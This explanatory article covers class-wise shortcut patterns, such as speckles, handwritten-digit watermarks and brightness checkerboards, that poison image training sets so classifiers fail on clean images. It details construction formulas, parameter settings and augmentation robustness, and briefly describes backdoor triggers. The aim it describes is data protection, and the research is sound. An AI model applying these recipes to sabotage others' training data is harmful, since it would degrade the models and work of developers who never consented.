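# Class-wise shortcut patterns in data poisoning: disrupting training while preserving visible image features

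## What is a class-wise shortcut pattern, and why would anyone add one to training images?

A class-wise shortcut pattern is an identical mark added to every training image of one class, with a different mark for each class. All the cat pictures might carry one faint scatter of speckles and all the ship pictures another. A neural network trained on these pictures can tell cats from ships by the speckles, and it may never learn what a cat looks like. People still see cats and ships. The technique is a form of data poisoning, the practice of altering training data to change what a model learns. A publisher marks the images and releases them, and a trainer builds a model from them.

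### Training images, test images and chance

In supervised image classification, a developer trains a model on a training set of images, each with a label that names its class. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The developer keeps other images aside as a test set, because a model can do very well on its training images and badly on new ones. Clean test accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the trained model classifies correctly.

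The experiments often use two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and the 2012 ImageNet challenge set. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). It is split into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class, so random guessing gets 10% right. The ImageNet set has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and random guessing gets 0.1% right. The experiments usually train ResNet-18, an 18-layer neural network for images.

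In *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-18 trained on unmodified CIFAR-10 reached about 95% accuracy on clean test images. The same kind of network reached 16.4%, not far above guessing, when a computed class-wise pattern was added to the training images. This drop of nearly 79 percentage points is the disruption that the pattern causes.

### Shortcuts, accidental and planted

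Neural networks can learn shortcuts even when nobody adds them to the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its best-known example, a network can label cows correctly by detecting the grass that appears in most photographs of them. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrated the result with recognition software that correctly identified cows on Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on a beach.

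Geirhos and colleagues describe another case that is closer to a planted mark. A classifier meant to find pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the picture. It could then make reasonably good predictions based on how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) exploited this weakness in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*. They define an adversarial shortcut as a pattern deliberately added to training images so that the network will rely on it. They built three kinds, using bright pixels, visible watermarks and changes of brightness. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined faint perturbations that other groups had computed by heavy optimisation. They concluded that these also worked as shortcuts, because they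 were simpler to learn than the objects.

A natural shortcut, such as grass in photographs of cows, also appears in the test photographs if they come from the same source as the training photographs. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the fault stays hidden until someone tests the model on a cow on a beach. A planted pattern exists only in the released images, so accuracy collapses on clean test images, which lack it. But a trainer who tests only on images held back from the released collection may not notice the problem, because those images contain the pattern too.

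### One pattern per class, or one per image

Huang and colleagues describe two basic forms. In the class-wise form, the publisher releases an image x with label y as x′ = x + δ_y, where δ_y is an array of small numbers added to the image's brightness values. Each class has one δ, so CIFAR-10 requires ten. In the sample-wise form, the publisher computes a separate change for each image i and releases x′_i = x_i + δ_i, which requires 50,000 changes for the CIFAR-10 training set.

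Using one pattern per class takes less work and is more flexible than making a separate change for each image, but Huang and colleagues warn that such a pattern is also easier to expose. Yu and colleagues note that a trainer who obtains one original image and its marked version can subtract the original to recover the pattern, then remove it from every other image of that class. They therefore prefer sample-wise changes, which differ for each image, when many people contribute the data. In practice the two forms are more similar than their formulas suggest, since Yu and colleagues found that the sample-wise perturbations of one class tend to cluster.

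Adding a mark to the image is the most common way to apply it, but there are others. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods that keep data out of models, use a general operator in place of the plus sign. Evtimov and colleagues overwrite some pixels and multiply others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, describe further designs, including one that alters a single pixel and one that runs each class through its own convolution, a filter that recomputes every pixel from its neighbours. The mark also need not be identical on every image of a class. A publisher can draw a new version for each image from a family determined by the label alone, such as a different handwritten zero for each airplane.

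### How this differs from backdoors and targeted poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by the kind of failure they produce. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few inputs that the attacker has picked, such as a photograph of a particular person. Backdoor poisoning makes a model misclassify any input that contains a trigger. Class-wise shortcut patterns are a clean-label form of availability poisoning, which means the attacker changes the images but leaves the labels correct.

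Class-wise patterns are most similar to backdoors, which also rely on a mark paired with a label. In the first backdoor attack, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choosing. The model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor attacker wants to use the mark at test time to trigger the chosen label, and wants the model to work normally otherwise. Someone who publishes images with a class-wise pattern doesn't need the mark after training, because the model fails when the mark is missing. Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as data protection because a backdoored model still performs well on clean images.

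Yu and colleagues distinguish backdoor from availability attacks somewhat differently, observing that backdoor attacks add the same trigger to many samples, while advanced availability attacks use a different perturbation for each. By that criterion, a class-wise pattern would look like a backdoor trigger. The effect on clean test images seems the better criterion, and it places the pattern firmly among availability attacks.

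Researchers use several names for roughly the same thing. "Availability attack" comes from computer security, where availability means that people can use a resource. "Unlearnable examples" is Huang and colleagues' term for the altered images, and an unlearnable dataset is a training set made of them. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, use "delusive attacks" for attacks that slightly perturb correctly labelled training images to raise test error. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) classes delusive attacks as a kind of availability attack. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, list "generalization attacks" as another name. All of these terms cover both class-wise and sample-wise patterns, and much of the work that uses them concerns sample-wise ones.

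### Who would do this, and is it an attack?

People usually add class-wise shortcut patterns to stop companies from training on pictures collected without permission. Yu and colleagues cite a private company that gathered more than three billion face images without users' consent to build commercial face recognition. Evtimov and colleagues point to the *New York Times* report of January 2020 on Clearview AI as a sign that anti-scraping technology and legal agreements had not protected people. They are also concerned about copyright and deepfakes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that artists and Getty Images sued Stability AI in 2023, and that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content. They argue that courts and regulators mostly respond after images have been misused, while owners can mark their images before releasing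 them.

A photographer who marks a portfolio this way is protecting it, but a developer who trains on the portfolio and gets a useless model would see the marking as sabotage. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, follow convention in calling it protection but concede that it counts as an attack when used, for instance, by a firm that wants to harm a competitor. Tao and colleagues start by treating it as an attack, and recall that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab was accused of poisoning rivals' products, an accusation it denied.

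This is why the words "attacker" and "defender" refer to different parties in different papers. In January 2021, Huang and colleagues called the publisher the defender. A month later, Tao and colleagues called the publisher the attacker and the trainer the defender. A method for learning from marked images despite the marks is therefore an attack in the first paper's terms and a defence in the second's, so a reader has to check which party a paper calls the defender to understand what it means by "robustness".

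The papers agree more about what each side can do. Huang and colleagues assume that the publisher alters the images once, before release, and cannot revise them afterwards or interfere with training. Liu and colleagues assume that the trainer has full access to the marked images but not to the originals or the patterns. The trainer also chooses the model and the training procedure.

The assumption about how much of the training set the publisher controls is weaker. Huang and colleagues let the publisher modify only their own share of the data, yet the main comparisons add patterns to every training image, which they call an extreme case. An organisation that releases a whole dataset could do this, but someone with a few hundred holiday photographs could not. In face recognition, however, each person is a class, so one user might at least be able to add the pattern to most of a class.

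### Two goals that pull apart

According to Evtimov and colleagues, the publisher has two requirements. The first is that the images keep their semantics. Ideally nobody could tell a modified image from the original, but at the least the objects, shapes and colours should survive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a selfie that must still serve as a profile picture. Fidelity here means this closeness to the original. The second requirement is that models trained on the modified images have low accuracy on clean test images. Liu and colleagues write this as a nested optimisation problem. The trainer picks the parameters that minimise loss on the modified images, and the publisher, anticipating this, picks the modifications that maximise the resulting model's loss on clean images.

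The goals may conflict because making a pattern cover more pixels, or change them more, gives the network a clearer signal and makes the pattern harder to remove, but also makes it easier to see. Li and colleagues list this trade-off among the field's open difficulties. It need not be severe, since people and networks are sensitive to different things. Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns (very fine detail) that networks pick up and human eyes almost miss. A publisher hopes to use this difference to disrupt training with little visible change to the image.

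To keep changes small, most papers set a perturbation budget, which is a cap on the size of the change under some measure:

- An L∞ budget caps the change to any single value. The common limit of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.
- An L2 budget caps the overall size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
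- An L0 budget caps how many pixels or values change at all, however strongly.

These measures can give very different results for the same picture. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, shifting all of them by 8/255 makes a change with an L2 size of about 1.74, and turning one black pixel white makes one of about 1.73. A viewer could easily overlook the first change and spot the second. Staying within a budget also doesn't prove that a change is invisible. Huang and colleagues take the claim that 8/255 is imperceptible from earlier research, and Liu and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues for it.

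Trainers routinely alter images during training, often for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Data augmentation varies the training images at random, for example by flipping them left to right or cropping them, so that the model does not depend on exact positions. To be useful, a pattern must still work after these changes. In adversarial training, the trainer searches at each step for the change to each image, within a set size limit, that most raises the model's loss, and then trains on the changed image with its correct label. Researchers developed this method to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered at test time to make a trained model misclassify them. NIST notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean data. Tao and colleagues applied it to poisoned training sets, reasoning that the unmarked original lies within the range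 of changes that the trainer searches.

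## How were the first adversarial shortcuts built, and how well did they work?

Evtimov and colleagues coined the term "adversarial shortcut" in June 2021, in a short paper for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. Huang and colleagues had published class-wise patterns five months earlier, but they needed a neural network to compute each one. Evtimov and colleagues instead used random speckles, handwritten numbers, and patches of light and shade. Each kind has a setting that a publisher can adjust to disrupt training more or preserve the picture better.

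Zhang and colleagues' 2026 survey, *SoK*, defines shortcuts as patterns made without gradients, meaning without calculating how the loss responds to small changes in the network or the image. By that definition, Huang and colleagues' computed noise is not a shortcut, even though Yu and colleagues found that it works as one.

Evtimov (2021), in *Disrupting Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same study, describes the aim as letting people view and understand images without letting developers train models on them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, can do the reverse. The idea for the method came from research on accidental shortcuts. In one experiment Evtimov cites, researchers drew coloured lines on training images so that the lines correlated with the labels, and test accuracy fell by 10%. Evtimov set out to design marks that would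 reduce accuracy much more.

### Speckles at full brightness

For the sparse pixel pattern, the publisher first makes a mask Δ_k for each class k. The mask has one entry for every colour value in an image. To fill an entry, the publisher draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ = 0.2. The entry becomes 1 if the number exceeds 0.5, the middle of a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise it becomes 0. The publisher then changes every training image x of that class by the formula

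x′ = (1 − Δ_k) ⊙ x + Δ_k · x_max

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and x_max is the highest possible brightness. Where the mask holds a 0, the image stays as it was. Where it holds a 1, the value jumps to the maximum. The publisher draws each mask only once, so all the ships have speckles in the same places and all the cats have them in other places.

The dial is μ. At μ = 0.01, a draw has to land 0.49 above the mean to produce a speckle. That is 2.45 standard deviations, which happens with probability P(N(0.01, 0.2) > 0.5), or about 0.7%. Of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, 22 change on average. The same calculation gives the expected numbers for other settings:

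| μ | Chance that a value changes | Values changed, of 3,072 | Pixels affected, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 19 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 22 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 70 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 205 | 192 |

Evtimov and colleagues describe the setting μ = 0.01 as changing 22 of 3,072 pixels, but the image has only 1,024 pixels, and 3,072 is the number of colour values (one red, one green and one blue per pixel). Because the publisher draws separately for each colour, most affected pixels change in only one of the three, which produces scattered coloured dots. A black pixel changed this way turns pure red, green or blue, and a white pixel stays white.

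Evtimov and colleagues use μ = 0 to label the unmodified dataset in their plots, but their formula would still change about 19 values per image at that setting, as the first row of the table shows. Presumably they left those images alone. The plotted step from 0 to 0.01 therefore looks tiny, although it takes each image from no speckles to 22. A publisher who wanted fewer than 19 speckles would need a negative μ. At about −0.18, the formula changes one value per image.

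Even 22 speckles give a network ample information about the label. Two masks drawn independently at μ = 0.01 share only 0.16 entries on average, so almost every speckle belongs to a single class. Any one speckle is therefore a good predictor of the label, and the same 22 appear on every image of the class.

### Handwritten class numbers

The watermark method prints each image's class number on the image. The digits come from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten numerals. In CIFAR-10 the airplane class has the number 0, so the publisher picks a random handwritten zero for each airplane. ImageNet watermarks need up to three digits, so a Pembroke Welsh corgi, class 263, gets a 2, a 6 and a 3.

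Evtimov and colleagues chose handwriting because earlier work had found that watermarks are harder to remove when their shape varies. The variation also makes the digits harder to learn than the speckles, since the network has to recognise zeros written in different ways. On ImageNet it must also distinguish the order of the digits, because classes 263 and 236 have the same ones. Handwritten digits are still much easier for networks to tell apart than photographs of animals.

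If M is a picture of the digits that holds 1 on the strokes and 0 elsewhere, the marked image is

x′ = α · M + (1 − α) · M · x + (1 − M) · x

Away from the strokes, M is 0, so x′ = x. On a stroke, x′ = α + (1 − α) · x, which blends the original value with full brightness in proportions set by α. At α = 0 the image is unchanged, and at α = 1 the digit completely hides the pixels beneath it.

At α = 0.5, a dark value of 0.2 under a stroke becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, while a light value of 0.9 rises only to 0.95. The digit is therefore obvious on dark fur and faint on a pale sky. At this setting the blend also halves the contrast between neighbouring values under the stroke, so outlines and textures there become weaker but don't disappear.

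### Squares of light and shade

Evtimov and colleagues worried that a trainer could remove speckles and watermarks by simple means, because both stand out from the picture. They designed brightness modulation to be harder to undo. The publisher builds a mask B_k for each class by repeating one procedure T times: pick a random point, place a square around it, and decide by the toss of a coin whether to darken or brighten everything in the square. Darkening multiplies the values by γ, and brightening multiplies them by 2 − γ. The squares overlap, and the result resembles an irregular checkerboard. The publisher then multiplies every image of the class by the mask:

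x′ = B_k ⊙ x

Evtimov and colleagues used T = 32 squares for CIFAR-10 and T = 600 for the larger ImageNet pictures. The strength parameter γ ranges from 1, which has no effect, down to 0.5. At γ = 0.9, each square multiplies the pixel values it covers by 0.9 or 1.1, so a value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes 90 or 110. Two overlapping darkening squares reduce it to 81, while a darkening square and a brightening square leave it at 99. At γ = 0.7, a single square changes 100 to 70 or 130.

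Because the mask multiplies pixel values, the pattern is strongest in the bright parts of a picture and vanishes in black areas. Its appearance also depends on the size of the checkerboard's squares, which Evtimov and colleagues do not specify.

All three constructions take little computation. The publisher needs ten masks for CIFAR-10 (or ten folders of handwritten digits) and one pass over the images, and can mark new pictures as they arrive. The publisher doesn't have to guess which network the trainer will use, because the design doesn't involve one, but does need a label for each picture. Evtimov and colleagues assume that a trainer who receives the images without labels can reconstruct the labels.

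### Results on CIFAR-10

Evtimov and colleagues marked the whole CIFAR-10 training set and left the test images clean. They trained four kinds of network (ResNet-18, DenseNet-201, VGG-11 and SqueezeNet) for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. For each network they tried four learning rates, which control the size of each training update, and four random seeds. If they ran every combination, that makes 16 runs per network for each shortcut setting. They kept the best accuracy on clean images.

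Keeping the best run makes the test harder for the publisher than it would be in practice, because a trainer who has only marked images can't tell which of the 16 models does best on clean ones.

Trained on unmodified CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 classified just over 70% of the clean test images correctly. Adding speckles to the training images at μ = 0.01 reduced its accuracy to at most 40%, and watermarks at α = 0.5 and brightness modulation at γ = 0.9 each brought it below 40%. These patterns required no optimisation, yet they lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points. A model at 40% has still learned something about the objects, since guessing gets 10%. By comparison, Huang and colleagues' computed class-wise noise had left a ResNet-18 at 16.4%.

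The clean baseline of just over 70% is low, compared with about 95% for the same type of network in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the difference to limited computing power or too little tuning. Another likely reason is that they used networks from the software library torchvision unchanged. Lightning AI's *PyTorch Lightning CIFAR10 ~94% Baseline Tutorial* explains that torchvision's ResNet is designed for ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and needs changes for CIFAR-10. The unchanged network shrinks a 32 by 32 picture to 8 by 8 before it reaches most of the layers, so the tutorial replaces the first layer and removes the pooling step after it.

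All the runs used the same procedure, so the comparison between marked and unmarked images is fair, but the models were weak. A better network might learn more about the objects despite the pattern, or it might pick up the pattern faster, and we can't tell which from the 40% figure.

*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) offers some support from a separate experiment with equally simple marks. It added a dot to every CIFAR-10 training image and coloured it by class, so all cars had a blue dot. The clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 75.1% to 28.5%. When the dot's position indicated the class instead of its colour, accuracy fell to 41.9%. In a two-class task with grey pictures of geese and pelicans from ImageNet, a logo or a text watermark lowered accuracy from 78.9% to about 52%, close to chance. The experiment confirms that crude visible marks work,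 but these models also had a low baseline, so it doesn't show how well the marks work against a well-tuned network. The dots were also easy to defeat, as a small extra network that learned to paint over them restored accuracy to 70.5% for the coloured dots.

### ImageNet, and the gap between training and test accuracy

On ImageNet, Evtimov and colleagues trained only ResNet-18, using the default settings of a public training script, because they lacked the computing power to try others. When trained on unmodified images, the model easily passed 50% accuracy on clean test images. When trained on images with speckles at μ = 0.01 or watermarks at α = 0.5, its best accuracy was below 30%. Speckles at μ = 0.01 change about 1,075 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image, the same share as on CIFAR-10. They report no ImageNet accuracy for brightness modulation.

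A model with nearly 30% accuracy on 1,000 classes has still learned a good deal about the objects, and a trainer might find some use for it. All these numbers come from one configuration, so they don't show how much the result would vary with another network, learning rate or seed.

The most telling result is a plot of the network's accuracy during training. Accuracy climbed to as much as 90% on the speckled training images, but on clean images it stopped improving within the first several epochs and stayed low. Evtimov and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the simple pattern of each class instead of the objects. The same network trained on unmodified ImageNet shows no such gap, which supports their conclusion. If the network were only memorising individual training images, it should have been able to do so without the speckles too.

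A more direct check would be to put the ship pattern on clean pictures of cats and see whether the model classifies them as ships, but Evtimov and colleagues did not report one. They also did not treat the gap as something a trainer might notice, though even a few clean images would be enough to measure it.

### Was the comparison with a computed attack fair?

Evtimov and colleagues also compared their patterns with a rival method from *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, March 2021). This method starts with a network trained on clean images and calculates which change to its parameters would make it worse at classifying those images. It then adjusts each training image, by at most 8/255 per value, until training on the adjusted images pushes the parameters in that direction. Each round of adjustment takes 240 steps, and the method repeats the search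 from eight random starting points.

They shared a version of CIFAR-10 altered in this way. In Evtimov and colleagues' set-up, models trained on it reached up to 60% accuracy on clean images, while models trained on the hand-made patterns reached 40% or less. Evtimov concluded in the dissertation that hand-made patterns might protect datasets better than gradient-based ones.

That conclusion rests largely on one comparison, and the two methods had very different limits on how much they could change an image. Fowl and colleagues could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, while a speckle can change a value by the full 255. Raising 22 values by half the brightness range also makes a larger change in L2 norm, about 2.35, than the maximum of 1.74 that 8/255 allows. When Fowl and colleagues doubled their limit to 16/255, accuracy on a ResNet-18 whose training setup they had not known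 in advance fell from 55.34% to 43.14%, close to what the speckles achieved. Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the rival method might disrupt training more with other parameters.

Evtimov and colleagues' low baseline also makes the method look less disruptive. In Fowl and colleagues' own test with an unfamiliar training set-up, the 8/255 changes lowered accuracy from 93.16% to 55.34%, a drop of 38 points. Evtimov and colleagues found a similar accuracy with the altered images, up to 60%, but started from just over 70%, so the same method appears to lower accuracy by little more than 10 points. Most of the difference between the two drops comes from the clean models, and hardly any from the altered data.

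It was also one of the weaker computed methods. In June 2021 the same group published a stronger one in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021). The new method changes each picture so that an already trained network mistakes it for another class, but keeps its correct label. The paper tested several attacks on a ResNet-18, all with a budget of 8/255. The network scored 94.56% after training on clean CIFAR-10, 53.67% with the March method, 19.85% with Huang and colleagues' unlearnable examples, and 6.25% with the new method, which is worse than guessing.

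Evtimov and colleagues did not test their patterns against Huang and colleagues' noise, which had been public since January, and they cite it only in a list of targeted attacks. Their comparison shows that a very simple pattern can beat an elaborate optimisation when the two are not held to the same limit on visible change, but not that hand-made patterns were the most disruptive available, even in the month they appeared.

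### Which patterns survived augmentation?

Evtimov and colleagues also trained on marked CIFAR-10 images with what they call aggressive augmentation. Each time the training program used an image, it cropped it at random to 28 by 28 pixels, sometimes mirrored it, shifted it by up to a tenth of its size and rotated it by up to 30 degrees. It also changed the brightness by up to 80% and the contrast slightly. In a second test, which used only the speckles, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 13 steps on the 255-step scale.

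The speckles remained effective in both tests, and the best accuracy a model could reach stayed the same. Watermarks also remained effective under the augmentation. The speckles may have survived because a crop to 28 by 28 keeps 77% of the pixels, so about 17 of the 22 altered values remain on average, and noise of 13 steps hardly hides a value at the top of the scale.

Evtimov and colleagues designed brightness modulation to be the hardest pattern to remove, but it was the one that failed. At γ = 0.9, the augmentation made the pattern ineffective and the network learned the objects. All the changes were applied together, so it is unclear which was responsible. The brightness changes seem an unlikely cause, because they scale the whole picture and preserve the ratio between a dark square and its bright neighbour. Cropping, shifting and rotating move the squares, which probably does more harm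 to a faint pattern defined only by the positions of its light and dark areas.

Evtimov and colleagues recommended γ = 0.70 instead, and noted that it makes the pattern more visible. The factors change from 0.9 and 1.1 to 0.7 and 1.3, so each square alters the image three times as much. A publisher who wants the pattern to survive ordinary training therefore has to accept more visible distortion than at the original setting of γ = 0.9.

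The study does not measure how much the shortcuts visibly damage the images. Evtimov and colleagues state that their changes have minimal impact on the meaning of the images, and they print examples at various settings so that readers can judge. Evtimov's dissertation includes a formula requiring a low distance between the original and marked images, but never chooses a distance or reports one. Nor did the researchers test the images with human viewers. The settings μ = 0.01, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 all hold CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 40% or less, but the three parameters have no common scale. A publisher therefore can't tell whether coloured dots, a faint numeral or a faint checkerboard would cause the least visible damage for that level of disruption. The dissertation leaves the tools for such a comparison to future work.

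## Why does a network learn the pattern and not the object?

If a pattern of dots is enough to label every training image correctly, a network that has learned the dots has almost no loss left to reduce, so it gains little by also learning what a ship looks like. This is the main explanation for why class-wise patterns work. Researchers have tested two of its implications, that the pattern is easier to fit than the object and that a trained network relies on the pattern when the two disagree.

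### How easy are the patterns to fit?

Yu and colleagues used a linear classifier to measure how easy the patterns are to learn. For each class, the classifier multiplies every brightness value in an image by a fixed weight and adds the results into a score. It then picks the class with the highest score. This method is far too simple for photographs, and it fitted only 49.9% of the training labels on unmodified CIFAR-10 images.

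They then trained the classifier on the perturbations alone, each labelled with its image's class. They tested five kinds, all with a separate perturbation for each image. The classifier fitted four kinds with 100% accuracy and the fifth with 91.5%. The methods behind these perturbations had different and even opposite aims. Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise lowers a network's training loss, while Fowl and colleagues' adversarial noise raises the loss of an already trained network. Neither method is designed to make the perturbations linearly separable, yet both do.

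With one fixed pattern per class, separability comes for free, as Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* Any ten patterns will do, provided no two are the same. To see why, let a linear classifier give an input z the following score for class k, where δ_k is that class's pattern:

s_k(z) = δ_k · z − ½‖δ_k‖²

On a marked image x + δ_y, the correct class y then leads any other class j by

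½‖δ_y − δ_j‖² + (δ_y − δ_j) · x

The first term comes from the patterns and is positive whenever they differ, while the second comes from the picture and can be positive or negative. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 pattern is randomly +8/255 or −8/255, the first term is about 3.0. Once the classifier has corrected for the average picture, the second typically shifts the lead by only about 0.6. No single value makes a visible difference, but together they add up to a signal about five times as large as the interference from the picture. Consistent with this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier reached 100% training accuracy on the marked images themselves for all four class-wise sets they tried.

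Yu and colleagues also generated perturbations from random numbers, without using a neural network, and designed them only to be linearly separable. Generating them took less than three seconds, and they cut a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%. Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is sufficient for disruption.

Yu and colleagues' own ablation weakens that conclusion. Their successful perturbations consisted of square patches, each filled with one random number. When they drew every value separately, using the same method to make the classes separable, the network still learned the objects under ordinary random cropping and flipping. So to keep a network from learning the objects, a separable pattern must also have a form that survives augmentation.

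### What happens when pattern and object disagree?

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) recoloured a single pixel at the same position in every image of a class. They trained a ResNet-18 on the marked images, then randomly shuffled the perturbations among the training images, so that a cat image might carry the pixel for ships. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the label of the perturbation.

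A network that recognises objects and ignores the perturbations should score about 10% on this test, because one image in ten happens to receive a perturbation from its own class. A network trained on clean images scored 9.82% with the one-pixel patterns and 9.97% with error-minimising noise. The network trained on one-pixel patterns followed the pattern on 72.43% of images, and the one trained on error-minimising noise did so on 48.97%.

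The 72.43% may be an underestimate. Wu and colleagues' formula defines each perturbation as the target colour minus the original pixel's colour. Adding it to another picture produces the target colour only if both pictures had the same colour at that spot.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on other methods in 2026 and mostly found a stronger effect. The team computed its own perturbations with a linear classifier. Networks trained on them relied on the perturbation to classify 96.60% of shuffled training images and 96.36% of unseen test images, so memory of particular images can't explain the result.

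Robust error-minimising noise, a variant designed to withstand adversarial training, was the one exception. It left a network with 20.02% accuracy on the clean training images, but the network's predictions followed the shuffled noise only 17.71% of the time. The network had learned neither the objects nor a pattern that still worked on other images. Perhaps this noise indicates the label only in combination with the image it was computed for. That is unlikely for a pattern that is identical across a class.

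### How gradient descent leaves the object unlearned

A network could learn both the pattern and the object, and it would then still work on clean images. It fails to learn the object because of how the loss controls the size of each training step.

Take a task with two classes and reduce each image to two numbers. The pattern measurement is +1 for cats and −1 for ships. The object measurement is +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for ships, because the object gives a weaker signal. The model multiplies the measurements by two weights, w_p and w_o, which both start at zero, and adds the results. A positive total means cat. If q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, then each step of gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss changes the weights by

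Δw_p = η (1 − q) · 1 and Δw_o = η (1 − q) · 0.3

where η is the learning rate. Both weights share the factor 1 − q, which is the model's remaining error.

1. At the start, q is 0.5. Both weights grow, the pattern's more than three times as fast.
2. As the pattern's weight grows, q rises on every image, and 1 − q shrinks for both weights.
3. When q reaches 0.99, w_p is about 4.2 and w_o about 1.3. The steps are now a fiftieth of their original size.
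4. On a clean image, which lacks the pattern, the model has only the object to go by and gives the correct label a probability of 0.59.

Training on unmarked images would raise w_o to about 15 before the model reached 99% confidence. With the pattern present, w_o would reach 15 only after 1 − q had fallen to about 10⁻²⁴, and no real training run lasts that long.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The researchers altered pictures of cats and dogs so that light intensity revealed the class, much as a class-wise pattern does, then trained an ordinary deep network on them and tested it on unaltered pictures. Whiskers and body shapes were still in the training data, but the network did not learn them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reproduced the effect with points in a plane. A slight shift of the data made the two classes separable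 along the horizontal axis alone, and the network then ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not change this.

In the example with two weights, the object weight is small but has the right sign, so the model would still classify every clean image correctly, only with less confidence. A deep network, however, has no ready-made measurement of the object. It has to learn one across many layers, which requires large, consistent gradients over a long stretch of training. If the pattern removes the loss early, much of this learning never happens.

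Wu and colleagues measured how far a network's parameters, or weights, moved from their random starting values during training, as the square root of the summed squared changes. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the network trained on one-pixel patterns had moved much less than the one trained on clean images. The clean-trained network classified 99.52% of the one-pixel images correctly, so a better set of weights was available. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern-trained network's failure to reach such weights to the known tendency of gradient descent in large networks to settle near its starting point. The distance is weak evidence for a separate mechanism, though, because a network that reaches 90% in fewer steps will usually have moved less.

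### Some networks learn the object first and then lose it

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) showed in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* that training often departs from the simplest account, in which the network learns the pattern at once and never learns the object. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 modified versions of CIFAR-10 and recorded both the final clean test accuracy and the highest reached during training.

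Two class-wise patterns led to almost the same final accuracy. Training with random noise that changed each pixel's colour separately ended at 11.64%, and training with a pattern that divided the image into four large, faintly tinted squares ended at 11.45%. But with the noise, the network reached 66.58% on clean images before its accuracy fell, while with the squares it never exceeded 24.51%. A linear classifier fits both patterns perfectly, so linear separability can't explain the difference.

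Speed better explains why a network learns the pattern and not the object. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, across the 25 datasets, the earlier the epoch in which training loss first fell below 0.5, the lower the peak accuracy tended to be. They had chosen the squares because convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, seem to favour local features.

A single tint over the whole image worked badly, with a final accuracy of 74.79%, possibly because there were too few tints. The method set red, green and blue each to one of two levels, which gives only eight tints for ten classes. At least two classes must have shared a tint, so the tint could not identify every label.

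Gradient starvation explains why a network stops improving on the object, but not why, with the fine noise, a network that classified two thirds of clean images correctly later fell to near chance. Wu and colleagues observed a similar loss when they took a ResNet-18 that had already learned clean CIFAR-10 and continued its training on one-pixel images. By their figures, a clean-trained network has very little error left on such images, yet the further training still led to weights that did badly on clean data. They point to the loss surface, which they found to be much flatter around the solution that uses the pattern than around the clean solution, making the pattern solution harder for training to leave. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that networks pretrained on other data can get around the shortcut, so prior knowledge of objects does not always disappear.

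### A pattern that no linear classifier can read

Because every method in Yu and colleagues' comparison had produced separable perturbations, linear separability looked like a requirement for disruption. The counterexample came from Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), who introduced a different kind of noise in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*. Each class has a rule for computing a noise value from its neighbours. In a window of 3 by 3 pixels, the ninth value is a weighted sum of the other eight:

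x_t = β₁x_{t−1} + β₂x_{t−2} + … + β₈x_{t−8}

The publisher fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides the window across the image to fill in the rest. Every image in a class uses the same coefficients β (one set per colour channel), but the random start differs, so each image gets different noise generated by the same rule.

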